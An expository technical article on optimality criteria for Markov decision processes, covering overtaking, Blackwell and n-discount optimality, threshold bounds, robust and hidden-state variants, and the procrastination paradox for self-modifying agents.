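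This comparison can put great weight on very unlikely delays. In one of their examples, the first action gives the agent an 11% chance of arriving at every attempt. The second gives a 50% chance at the first attempt and 10% at each later one. The second takes 6 attempts on average and the first about 9. If the target gives a reward of 1 at every step from arrival on, the second is also better for a discount factor close to 1. The first still overtakes the second, because its chance at each later attempt is 11% rather than 10%. Its probability of having arrived becomes higher than the second's only at the 53rd attempt, when both probabilities are about 99.8%.

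In a second example, every policy is overtaken by another. At each step the agent can take a steady action, which succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. Only once, it can instead take a hasty action, which succeeds with probability 3/4 but, if it fails, makes success impossible at the next step. After that, each step again succeeds with probability 1/2. A hasty action followed by an idle step fails with probability 1/4, the same as two steady actions. The hasty action therefore only moves part of the next step's chance of success one step earlier, and an agent that uses it is ahead only immediately afterward.

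An agent that takes the hasty action on a fixed date is ahead of the steady agent at one date and level with it afterwards. An agent that picks the date at random, giving every date some chance, is ahead of both at all late dates. But moving a little probability from an early date to all the later ones always produces a plan that is ahead from then on, so no such plan is best. The probability of haste, like the cake, can always be spread more thinly over the infinite number of days. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the same problem arises without randomized choices in a variant with random transitions, where taking a certain action one step later overtakes taking it now, and never taking it is overtaken too.

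These examples rely on probabilities that match exactly. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that if all the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, one deterministic stationary policy almost surely overtakes every other stationary policy from every starting state. Under a stationary policy, the probability of not having reached the target state eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. The policy with the smallest factor overtakes the others, and two deterministic policies have the same factor with probability zero. The same results hold for an agent that wants to avoid a state for as long as possible. The proof compares fixed transition matrices, so it does not cover policies that change over time, and they left open whether some deterministic stationary policy is never overtaken by any of those policies either.

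## What does Blackwell optimality settle, and where does it fail?

In Denardo and Miller's three-state example, neither u = 2, 0, 2, 0, … nor v, which is c followed by u, catches up with the other if c is between 0 and 2. Discounting can rank them. The discounted value of u is 2/(1 − γ²), and the discounted value of v is c plus γ times that amount. The discounted lead of u over v is therefore

2/(1 + γ) − c.

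If c = 1.1, u is better when γ is below 9/11 (about 0.82), and v is better for every γ above that. An agent that cares about the far future may have no particular reason to use γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99, but it doesn't have to choose between them, because v is better at both.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is discount-optimal from every starting state for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic stationary policy that is Blackwell optimal.

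### Why finite processes have a Blackwell-optimal policy

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, summarize the proof in two steps. The first shows that a stationary policy's value in each state is a rational function of γ, like 2/(1 − γ²) above. If the policy has reward vector r and transition matrix P, its values satisfy v = r + γPv. This is a system of linear equations, one per state, and Cramer's rule gives each state's value as a ratio of two determinants, both of which are polynomials in γ.

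The difference between two rational functions is also rational, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. So from a given starting state, two stationary policies have the same value either at every γ or at only finitely many values of γ between 0 and 1.

The second step uses the finite number of deterministic stationary policies, which is K^N with K actions in each of N states. The largest crossing point over all pairs of policies and all starting states, γ̄, is therefore below 1. Take any γ between γ̄ and 1, and a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal there, which exists by the contraction argument. For another policy to do better at some larger γ, the two policies' values would have to cross above γ̄, where there are no crossings. The chosen policy therefore stays optimal for every larger discount factor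 below 1.

*Blackwell Optimality*, a set of lecture notes, reaches the same conclusion by contradiction. With finitely many stationary policies, one must be optimal for infinitely many discount factors γ approaching 1. If it were not optimal for all γ close enough to 1, some other policy would have a higher value infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so the two policies' values would cross infinitely often.

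### Gain, bias and finer differences

Near γ = 1, the discounted value of a stationary policy has the expansion

v = g/(1 − γ) + h + h₁(1 − γ) + h₂(1 − γ)² + …,

where g is the gain and h is the bias. To see where the terms come from, suppose that the expected reward at step t is g + dₜ and that the deviations dₜ die out quickly. The constant part is worth g/(1 − γ). The deviations are worth d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …, which tends to their plain sum, h, as γ approaches 1. The next coefficient is h₁ = −(d₂ + 2d₃ + 3d₄ + …), which measures timing. It is larger when the good deviations come early and the bad ones late. In a process that cycles, the deviations do not die out, but the expansion still holds if averaged sums replace the plain ones.

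For Denardo and Miller's two streams, the expansions are

u: 1/(1 − γ) + 1/2 + (1 − γ)/4 + …
v: 1/(1 − γ) + (c − 1/2) − (1 − γ)/4 − …

Both have a gain of 1. The bias is larger for u if c is below 1 and for v if c is above 1. At c = 1 the biases are equal, so both choices are average-overtaking optimal, but only u is Blackwell optimal because its third term is larger.

Bruce Miller and Arthur Veinott studied this expansion in 1969, and in the same year Veinott built a ladder of criteria on it. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every rival π and every starting state,

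lim inf (1 − γ)^(−n) [v(π*) − v(π)] ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1.

For n = −1, the factor in front is 1 − γ, so only a difference in gain still counts as γ approaches 1. For n = 0 the factor is 1, so a difference in bias also counts. Each further increase of n by one multiplies the difference by another 1/(1 − γ), which makes one more term count. Stationary policies are therefore compared first by gain, then by bias if their gains are equal, then by h₁ if their biases are also equal, and so on up to hₙ.

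A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is n-discount optimal for every n. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) note in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* that in a finite process with N states, it is enough to check n = N − 2. Denardo and Miller's example has three states, so N − 2 = 1, and it does need n = 1 when c = 1.

With a fourth state, the agent can choose between doing nothing and taking the reward stream 1, −2, 1, followed by zeros. The stream sums to zero, so it has the same gain and bias as doing nothing. Its h₁ is −(−2 + 2), which is also zero. But its discounted value is 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1 − γ)², which is positive for every γ below 1, though only 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, so a Blackwell-optimal agent takes the stream.

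If all transitions are deterministic, the agent may not need such a large n. Allamigeon and colleagues proved that when rewards are also whole numbers between −W and W, some n of order √(N(1 + log W)) is always enough.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

If an agent knew a discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, it could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving one discounted problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the lowest such value the Blackwell discount factor. They point out that earlier papers often confused it with the value above which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal.

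Their example shows the difference. An agent chooses once among three streams, each followed by zeros:

- 1, 0, 0
- 0, 6, −8
- 0, 8/3, −16/9

The first choice is worth 1 at every γ. The second is worth more than 1 when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and less outside that range. The third is worth exactly 1 at γ = 3/4 and less everywhere else. Only the first choice is Blackwell-optimal, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But a program that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 may return the third choice, because it ties with the first there. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, not 1/2.

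Finding the same optimal policy at several discount factors does not prove that it is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed that for any finite list of discount factors between 0 and 1, some process with two policies has an optimal policy that changes at exactly those values. Since the last change can be arbitrarily close to 1, any general threshold above which the optimal policy stops changing must depend on the numbers that define the process.

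Their bound covers processes with rational data. Suppose there are N states, all transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with denominator m, and the numerators of the rewards are at most R in absolute value. The Blackwell discount factor is then below 1 − η, where

η = 1/(2k^(k/2+2)(L + 1)^k), with k = 2N − 1 and L = 2N·R·m^(2N)·4^N.

The proof turns each crossing of two values into a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and γ = 1 is always another root. A 1979 theorem by Siegfried Rump gives the minimum distance η between two different roots of such a polynomial.

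Allamigeon and colleagues improved the bound greatly in 2026. They replaced γ by the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. They also found that the proof only has to compare policies that differ in a single state, because a policy that no such change can improve is already discount-optimal. This roughly halves the degree of the polynomials and makes their coefficients much smaller. Let W be the largest absolute reward when rewards are whole numbers, M the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and B the largest number in row N + 1 of Pascal's triangle. Discount-optimal policies are then Blackwell optimal for every interest rate below

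1/(4·W·M^(N−1)·B).

Denardo and Miller's example with c = 1.1 illustrates the improvement. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes them whole numbers without changing the best choice, so N = 3, W = 20, M = 1 and B = 6.

| | Discount factor that is high enough |
|---|---|
| True threshold | Anything above 9/11 ≈ 0.818 |
| Bound of Allamigeon and colleagues | Anything above 480/481 ≈ 0.998 |
| Bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik | Within about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ of 1 |

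The number of digits needed to write down the older bound grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. Policy iteration is less suitable because its guaranteed maximum number of rounds grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

No bound of this type can avoid the factor M^(N−1). Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with a process that works like a lottery. In one version, which has only six states, each ticket costs 1 and the agent needs five lucky draws in a row, each with probability 1/10, to reach a state that pays 1 per step forever. The chance of winning is 1 in 100,000 and the prize is worth about 1/(1 − γ), so a ticket is worth buying only if γ is above roughly 0.99999. With deterministic transitions, the threshold can still approach 1 faster than any power of N, but the best upper and lower bounds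 remain far apart.

A program can also avoid thresholds by storing values as rational functions of γ instead of numbers. To compare two policies, it finds the sign of their difference just below γ = 1. At c = 1, for example, the value of u exceeds that of v by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so u is better however close γ is to 1. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan used rational functions to compute Blackwell-optimal policies in 2025. Older methods also work without a threshold. One runs the simplex algorithm on power series, and another solves three linear programs at each rung of the ladder.

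### Learning the policy from data

All these methods need the exact rewards and transition probabilities. If an agent has to estimate them from experience, small errors can lead it to decide a tie the wrong way.

In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2026) constructed a learning algorithm for each criterion in the hierarchy and for Blackwell optimality itself, whose probability of error tends to zero as data accumulate. They also proved that a learner can tell in finite time that it has enough data to stop if and only if the process has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, meaning one whose gain and bias solve the average-reward optimality equation. This condition is the same for every criterion, so in this respect identifying a Blackwell-optimal policy is no harder than identifying a gain-optimal one.

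The two-state process in which a poor agent can spend or invest shows why uniqueness matters. Always spending and always investing both average 3 per step, and both solve the equation. Always spending has the larger bias, so it is the only Blackwell-optimal policy. But if investing gave a reward of 0.001 instead of 0, always investing would average 3.0005 and become optimal. No finite sample can rule out such a small difference with certainty, and a learner that demanded more precision would face the same problem at 0.000001. The learner may therefore settle on the right policy early but never have enough evidence to stop checking.

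### Infinitely many states

Blackwell's proof does not carry over to infinitely many states, because there are then infinitely many stationary policies to compare. Ross's stopping example has no Blackwell-optimal policy, since the best stopping time grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Some infinite processes have a Blackwell optimal policy. *Blackwell Optimality* gives a queueing example from a 1976 paper by J. M. Harrison, in which one server handles two classes of customers and cannot interrupt a service. Class 1 pays more. If the server can keep up with all arrivals, one of two rules is optimal at every interest rate. Both rules serve class 1 first. When only class 2 is waiting, the full-priority rule serves it, while the restricted rule keeps the server idle until the next class 1 customer arrives.

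Suppose service times are exponentially distributed, class 1 customers pay 10 and arrive once every two service times on average, and class 2 customers pay 1. Although the queue can have any length, only the restricted rule and full priority need to be compared. The restricted rule is better at an interest rate of 50% per average service time, but full priority is better at every rate below about 24%. Harrison showed that full priority is always better once the interest rate is low enough, so it is Blackwell optimal.

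A Blackwell-optimal policy need not have the best long-run average. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. This can happen when an agent chooses once between a steady reward of 0.4 per step and the stream of 1s and 0s in blocks of doubling length, whose running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3. Discounting smooths the blocks, so as γ approaches 1, the stream's discounted value times 1 − γ stays within 0.003 of 1/2. The stream is therefore better for every γ close enough to 1, and choosing it is Blackwell optimal. But the lower limit of its running average is 1/3, so the steady reward is better under the lower-limit form of the average criterion.

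This conflict cannot arise if the Blackwell-optimal policy's running average converges, as it always does for a stationary policy in a finite process.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, called the uncertainty set, and it judges each policy by its worst case over that set. In the simplest version, the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for another. With finitely many states and actions, for each γ some deterministic stationary policy is then discount-optimal, so only finitely many policies still need to be compared. But their worst-case values may not be rational functions of γ.

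Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, proved that such a process can lack a Blackwell-optimal policy. They start from a process in which the agent receives a reward of 0 while it waits, but may at any step move to a harmless state or to a bad one where it receives −1 per step forever. If the probability of leaving is α, the probability of moving to the bad state can be as high as α(1 − α). A smaller α makes the agent more likely to end in the bad state, but it also delays the arrival, and discounting gives later losses less weight. The worst α is about 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, and it tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

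Now suppose the agent has two actions with slightly different uncertainty sets, whose boundaries cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. As γ increases, the worst case moves along each boundary, and the better action changes at every crossing. The optimal action therefore keeps changing, however close γ gets to 1.

The agent can still find a policy that is nearly optimal for all large γ. Grand-Clément and colleagues call a policy ε-Blackwell optimal if, for every γ close enough to 1, its worst-case discounted value times 1 − γ is within ε of the best possible. They proved that a single deterministic stationary policy always achieves this for every ε above 0, and that the policies that do so are exactly the deterministic stationary ones with the best worst-case long-run average reward. This guarantee is weak because, with the factor 1 − γ, a policy could lose 1,000 in undiscounted reward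 early on and still satisfy it.

Infinitely many crossings require an unusual uncertainty set. Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the set is "definable", which roughly means that polynomials and exponential functions are enough to describe it. A definable function of one variable cannot oscillate infinitely often on an interval, unlike sin(1/x) near zero. Most uncertainty sets used in practice are definable, including those that use a standard distance measure to limit how far a distribution can be from the estimated one.

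This remedy fails if the worst case for one action can depend on the worst case for other actions in the same state. The agent may then have to randomize its actions, and the best probabilities may change with γ. Grand-Clément and colleagues found such a process with no Blackwell-optimal policy, even though its uncertainty set has flat sides and finitely many corners.

### Hidden states

An agent may also know the probabilities but not see the state. In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* (2002), Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille give an example with two states and two actions. The agent starts in the wrong state. "Repair" earns nothing and, with probability 1/2, moves the agent to the right state, where it stays. "Collect" earns 1 in the right state and 0 in the wrong one, and leaves the state unchanged. The agent sees neither the state nor its rewards.

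After k repairs, the agent is still in the wrong state with probability 2^(−k). If it collects from then on, its discounted value times 1 − γ is γ^k(1 − 2^(−k)). The best number of repairs is 3 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.999. Each further repair halves the remaining risk but delays collection by one step, and the loss from that delay becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

No fixed sequence of actions is optimal for all large γ. A sequence that ends with collecting forever leaves some risk that another repair would have reduced. A sequence that ends with repairing forever stops earning. Any other sequence contains a "collect" followed directly by a "repair", and swapping the two improves the sequence once γ is close enough to 1. Randomizing does not help, because it only mixes such sequences.

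There are only two states, but the agent must act on its belief about them, which can take infinitely many values (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). In effect, the agent is on a ladder with a rising annuity, except that it can resume climbing after it starts to collect. If it repairs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … and collects at all other steps, it eventually reaches the right state with probability 1 and spends a vanishing share of its time on repairs. For every ε > 0, this policy is ε-optimal once γ is close enough to 1.

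Rosenberg and colleagues proved that, for each ε, every finite process with hidden states has a policy within ε of the best discounted value for all γ near 1, again after multiplying by 1 − γ. The same policy is within ε of the best average over n steps for all large n. They left open whether a single policy can always do this for every ε, as in the example.

Their theorem depends on the process behind the beliefs being finite. They cite an example by Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin with countably many visible states and deterministic transitions. The best discounted value times 1 − γ and the best n-step average converge to different limits in this example, and for small ε, no policy meets both parts of the guarantee.

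### Aversion to risk

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about expected reward. A risk-sensitive agent might instead maximize (1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)], where S is its discounted total reward and a negative θ means it dislikes risk. Discounting then shrinks both later rewards and the agent's aversion to risk about them. At step n the agent behaves as if θ were multiplied by about γⁿ, so its optimal policy can change over time even in a finite process.

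*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) discusses a process in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives an even chance of a reward of 8, and the other gives a sure 1 plus about a 10% chance of 8. With θ = −1 and γ = 0.99, the agent takes the safer option for roughly the first 50 steps and the riskier one after that. It switches later when γ is larger.

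Such policies need not be stationary, so the proof can no longer compare a finite list of them. Pitera and Stettner describe a weaker result for finite processes in which any state can follow any other in one step. If γ is close enough to 1, an agent maximizes the risk-sensitive long-run average by applying at every step the rule that the discount-optimal policy uses at some fixed step n. How close γ has to be depends on n.

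## What does each criterion advise when waiting always improves the outcome?

An agent facing the rising button, the unbounded button or the rising annuity can always get a higher payment by waiting one more step. With the fixed button, it loses nothing by waiting. The table lists the optimal policies for each button. "Any date" covers every policy that is certain to press eventually, and "none" means no policy is optimal.

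| Criterion | Fixed | Rising | Unbounded | Rising annuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 9 or 10 | Step 3 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | Step 1 | Step 6 | Step 99 or 100 | Step 6 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.999 | Step 1 | Step 9 | Step 999 or 1,000 | Step 9 |
| Total reward | Any date | None | No best date | All dates tie at infinity |
| Long-run average | Any date, or never | Any date, or never | Any date, or never | None |
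| Catching-up, average overtaking, 0-discount | Any date | None | None | None |
| Strict overtaking | Any date with a fixed limit | None | None | None |
| 1-discount, Blackwell | Step 1 | None | None | None |

### The fixed button

Pressing at step t has a discounted value of γ^(t−1). For every γ between 0 and 1, this value is largest at t = 1, so pressing at once is discount-optimal and therefore Blackwell optimal. Under the total-reward and catching-up criteria, any delay is acceptable as long as the agent is certain to press eventually. Under the long-run average criterion, the agent does not have to press at all.

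Impatience enters at a definite rung of the n-discount ladder. Pressing at step 1 beats pressing at step t by 1 − γ^(t−1), which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so all dates are 0-discount optimal. The next rung divides this difference by 1 − γ:

(1 − γ^(t−1))/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ + … + γ^(t−2), which tends to t − 1.

A delay of three steps now counts as a loss of 3, and only step 1 is optimal. A Blackwell-optimal agent has no particular discount factor, but it still prefers the earlier of two equal rewards.

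The strict overtaking criterion excludes some policies that are certain to press. For example, an agent that presses with probability 1/2 at every step is always slightly behind one that pressed at step 1. A policy that presses by a fixed deadline is optimal, even if the deadline is a million steps away.

### The rising button and the annuity

Waiting from step t to step t + 1 raises the rising button's payment by 2^(−t−1), but discounting removes a share 1 − γ of the new payment. The agent should wait if

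2^(−t−1) > (1 − γ)(1 − 2^(−t−1)).

The left side halves at every step and the right side approaches 1 − γ, so pressing eventually becomes better than waiting. At γ = 0.99, the agent waits at step 5 because the gain from waiting is 0.0156 and the loss is 0.0098. At step 6 the gain is 0.0078 and the loss is 0.0099, so it presses. Multiplying the mean lifetime, 1/(1 − γ), by ten delays the press by only about three steps. With a mean lifetime of a million steps, it is best to press at step 19.

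Under discounting, an annuity starting on any date is worth 1/(1 − γ) times a single payment of the same size on that date, so the best dates are the same for both buttons. Under the long-run average, the date matters only for the annuity, and a later start is always better, as on Maitra's line.

Starting the annuity at step t + 1 instead of step t forgoes one payment of 1 − 2^(−t) and raises every later payment by 2^(−t−1). The agent needs 2^(t+1) − 2 steps to recover the loss, which is 2 steps if t = 1, 2,046 if t = 10, and about two million if t = 20. Under the catching-up criterion, the length of the recovery doesn't matter, so each starting date is worse than the one after it.

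### The unbounded button

At the larger discount factors in the table, two consecutive steps tie as the best date, as steps 9 and 10 do at γ = 0.9. The earlier one is γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. The best date grows in proportion to the mean lifetime, whereas for the rising button it grew with its logarithm.

If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, an agent with γ = 0.99 that plans to press at step 100 dies before pressing in about 63% of runs. With the rising button, the agent plans to press at step 6 and dies before pressing in about 5% of runs.

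Every policy for this button has a long-run average of 0. Yet (1 − γ) times the best discounted value tends to 1/e, or about 0.37, as γ approaches 1. No single policy produces this limit, because reaching it requires the agent to press the button later as γ increases.

Randomized policies with infinite expected total reward tie under the total-reward criterion, but none of them is optimal under the finer criteria. Suppose an agent copies any policy but runs one step behind it. Whenever the copy presses, it receives 1 more than the original did. Under average overtaking and 0-discount optimality, the copy is therefore better by the original's probability of ever pressing. Under the catching-up criterion, the copy is ahead by nearly that amount at infinitely many dates, so the original is not optimal.

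For all three improving buttons, as in Ross's stopping example, the best date to press tends to infinity as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

### Impatience, indifference or no answer

Discounting sets a date for pressing because it makes later rewards worth less. That date depends on γ, which nothing about the button determines. In the first three cases, the long-run average ranks pressing and waiting equally, so it gives the agent no reason to do either. Undiscounted comparisons of accumulated reward settle only the case of the fixed button, and even there they don't specify when to press.

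An open date is harmless if the agent makes one plan and keeps to it, but it can be harmful if the agent chooses afresh at every step. With the fixed button and no discounting, "wait one step, then press" is an optimal plan at every step, so an agent that keeps adopting it never presses. In the terms of total-reward theory, each wait is conserving but the resulting policy is not equalizing.

### The procrastination paradox

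In the logical version of this failure, the agent puts off pressing a button because it can prove that it will press it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about this in a 2013 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how a self-improving AI could reason reliably about its future versions. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants the button pressed and does not care when. If the agent does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code.

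The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press or have found an argument that a press will come later. It concludes that there will be a press either way, so it can wait. The same argument is available at every step, so the agent never presses.

Fallenstein and Soares give the agent a default action and let it do something else only if it has a formal proof that the alternative is at least as good. Here the default is to press, which has a value of 1. The agent knows its successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will press unless the successor has a proof that waiting is at least as good. If everything the successor proves is true, waiting now also has a value of 1. This gives the agent the proof it needs, so it waits.

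The weak step is "if everything the successor proves is true". The successor uses the same proof system as the agent, so the agent has to assume that its own system is reliable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is stronger, showing that a system that proves "if this claim is provable, then it is true" already proves the claim. A system that proved this conditional for every claim would therefore prove every claim, including false ones.

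If the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it cannot make that assumption, so it finds no proof that waiting is safe and presses by default. Fallenstein and Soares point out that what keeps this agent from procrastinating is the Löbian obstacle, the same limitation that prevents it from justifying harmless changes to its own code, because it would have to trust the modified version's proofs. A good solution would have to allow those changes without bringing back the endless waiting.

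A self-improving agent can't avoid the question of trust by working out exactly what a smarter successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a later paper by the same two researchers, explains that if the agent could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason about the successor in more abstract terms.

### How far can an agent trust its successors?

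One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory Tₙ₊₁ add the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. It can wait at most seven times before a successor has to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because the agent can also modify itself only seven times.

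Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes an infinite chain of theories. Each theory Tₙ consists of the usual axioms of arithmetic plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, a mechanical check shows that any particular n encodes no such proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that every number passes this check, which is how the chain avoids contradicting Gödel's theorem.

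An agent can trust a successor's proof that X never happens if the successor's theory is consistent and a computer can check whether X has happened by any given date. If X did happen, it would happen at some definite date, and the theory could prove this by calculation. The theory would then contradict itself, because it also proves that X never happens. An agent can therefore trust its successors' proofs that they will never destroy the world. Consistency is not enough for liveness properties, such as "someone eventually presses the button". If that claim is false, no calculation up to a finite date can refute it, so a theory can prove it and still be consistent.

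In an earlier chain of theories by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, each theory trusted the next about all claims. Fallenstein notes that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning they prove some false statements without contradicting themselves. A row of button agents shows how this can happen, since each agent proves that the button will be pressed but none presses it.

With discounting, the agent's goal becomes a claim that a finite check can refute if it is false. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. An action is at least as good as the default if, at every date, its discounted reward so far plus the most it could still earn is at least the default's discounted reward up to any date. If the action is worse, this condition fails at some date. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that waits forever instead of collecting 1 immediately fails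 the condition after 22 steps, when the most it could still earn drops below 1, to 0.985. Fallenstein and Soares use this version of the goal to let each agent in an endless chain trust the next one's proofs about discounted reward.

### The same gap without proofs

The failure can also occur when agents use a reflective oracle instead of formal proofs. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. Let qᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later agent presses. Agent i must press if qᵢ₊₁ is below 1. If qᵢ₊₁ equals 1, the agent is indifferent and may press or not.

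Suppose some qᵢ were below 1. Then qᵢ₊₁ would also be below 1, because a later press counts for agent i too. Agent i would therefore press, which would make qᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every qᵢ must equal 1. But then every agent is free to wait, and if they all do, the oracle's answers remain consistent, since each qᵢ only has to equal qᵢ₊₁. The oracle can thus consistently predict that a future press is certain even though no agent ever presses, much as x = 5 solved the Bellman equation for a button with a reward of 1.

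Probabilistic reasoning avoids Löb's theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and study agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the environment doesn't penalize it for how it thinks and its separate decisions don't fall into coordination traps. They are dissatisfied with a version of this result because it relies too heavily on the assumption about coordination.

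An agent that is wrongly certain the button will be pressed later is willing to wait and to leave its successors as they are, even though none of them will press it. Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that fails in almost the same way as the proof-based agents.

### No base case, and continuous utilities

One objection is that the agents' argument has no base case. Each agent's confidence depends on the next one's, and no agent ever presses, so nothing supports that confidence. In a finite chain, the last agent has no successor and must press, so the earlier agents are right to wait. The sequence from T₇ to T₀ works for this reason, since the theory's number counts down to zero.

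This diagnosis seems correct, but it does not supply a method. A person sees at once that pressing now is the safe choice, even in an endless chain. We still need a formal system that reaches this conclusion and also lets an agent trust its successors when trust is harmless. Endless chains may matter even though no machine runs forever, because they expose a proof system that can prove false claims about the agent's own future, and such a system could go wrong elsewhere.

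Agents can also have reasons to delay when there is a deadline. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study groups that must perform a costly action a certain number of times within a fixed period. They find that the agents, who each want the task done but prefer to contribute as little as possible, tend to put off the work. These agents delay because the work is costly and someone else might do it, whereas the agents in the paradox have no conflict of interest.

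Another response is to change the goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent that can learn in any computable environment, from rewards to utility functions over whole histories. In the paper, a utility function is continuous if events after step n can change a history's utility only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. With finitely many actions and observations, continuity guarantees an optimal policy, by the same compactness argument that works for discounting. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. The paper's example is a button that gives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if pressed at step t.

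"Someone presses eventually" is not a continuous goal, because the utility can still turn out to be 0 or 1 after a million steps of waiting. If the fixed button's reward is discounted at γ = 0.9, the agent can get at most 0.9ⁿ after waiting n steps, which makes the goal continuous. The paradox then disappears even for an agent that completely trusts its successor, because a press now is worth 1 and a certain press at the next step is worth only 0.9.

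Continuity excludes some goals that people might have. Anyone who adopts it must accept that a good state of affairs that lasts long enough is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

### When waiting has a cost

Suppose each step of waiting reduces the agent's total reward by a fixed amount c > 0. With the fixed button, a press at step t yields a total of 1 − c(t − 1), so the agent should press at once, however small c is. The Bellman equation becomes x = max(1, x − c), whose only finite solution is x = 1, which eliminates the spurious values. The paradox also disappears, because waiting yields only 1 − c even if the successor is certain to press. Under the long-run average, never pressing is no longer acceptable because it averages −c, but all finite pressing dates remain tied.

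The rising button also has a best date without discounting if each step of waiting carries a penalty c. Waiting at step t raises the payment by 2^(−t−1), so the agent should press at step 3 if c = 0.1, step 6 if c = 0.01, and step 9 if c = 0.001. These dates match those for γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 because the payment is close to 1, which makes discounting act like a penalty of roughly 1 − γ per step. Under discounting alone, the best date moves later without limit as γ approaches 1, but with a fixed c it does not, and a Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

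With the unbounded button, a cost of c per step creates a best time to press only if c is at least 1, the amount by which the payment grows each step. At c = 1/2, pressing at step t yields (t + 1)/2 in total, so pressing later is still better. Waiting forever is now much worse than before, because the agent loses 1/2 per step forever. The annuity has no best date for any c. Each step of delay costs c once but raises every later payment, and the sum of those increases eventually exceeds any fixed amount. Even without this cost, the agent gave up nearly 1 per step by waiting, and there was still no best date.

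*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) looks for weaknesses that cause predictably bad decisions in unusual situations but rarely affect an agent's ordinary performance. One case is a reservoir of reward that doubles at every step, while each step of waiting subtracts a fixed upkeep from the agent's total. If the reservoir starts at 1 and the upkeep is also 1, emptying it at steps 1 to 5 yields totals of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 12. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the first four totals become 1, 0.8, 1.34 and 3.12, and later totals keep rising. An agent that looks only one step ahead empties the reservoir immediately and earns 1. An agent that looks two steps ahead always expects to gain by waiting, so it never empties the reservoir and its discounted total is −10.

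### Repeated gambles

An agent can also go wrong in this way while acting at every step. Suppose it starts with 1 and can either stop and keep what it has or flip a fair coin. Heads triples the amount and tails reduces it to zero. Each flip raises the expected amount by half, so stopping after k flips has an expected value of 1.5^k, and one more flip is always better. An agent that never stops flipping is certain to lose everything, after two flips on average.

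This has the same expected reward as a button that pays 1.5^(t−1) for certain. The criteria in the table compare only expected rewards, so they cannot distinguish the two. They count a plan to flip ten times as a payment of about 58, though it is a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 59,049. As with the doubling prize, discounting stops the agent only if γ is small enough, here at most 2/3.

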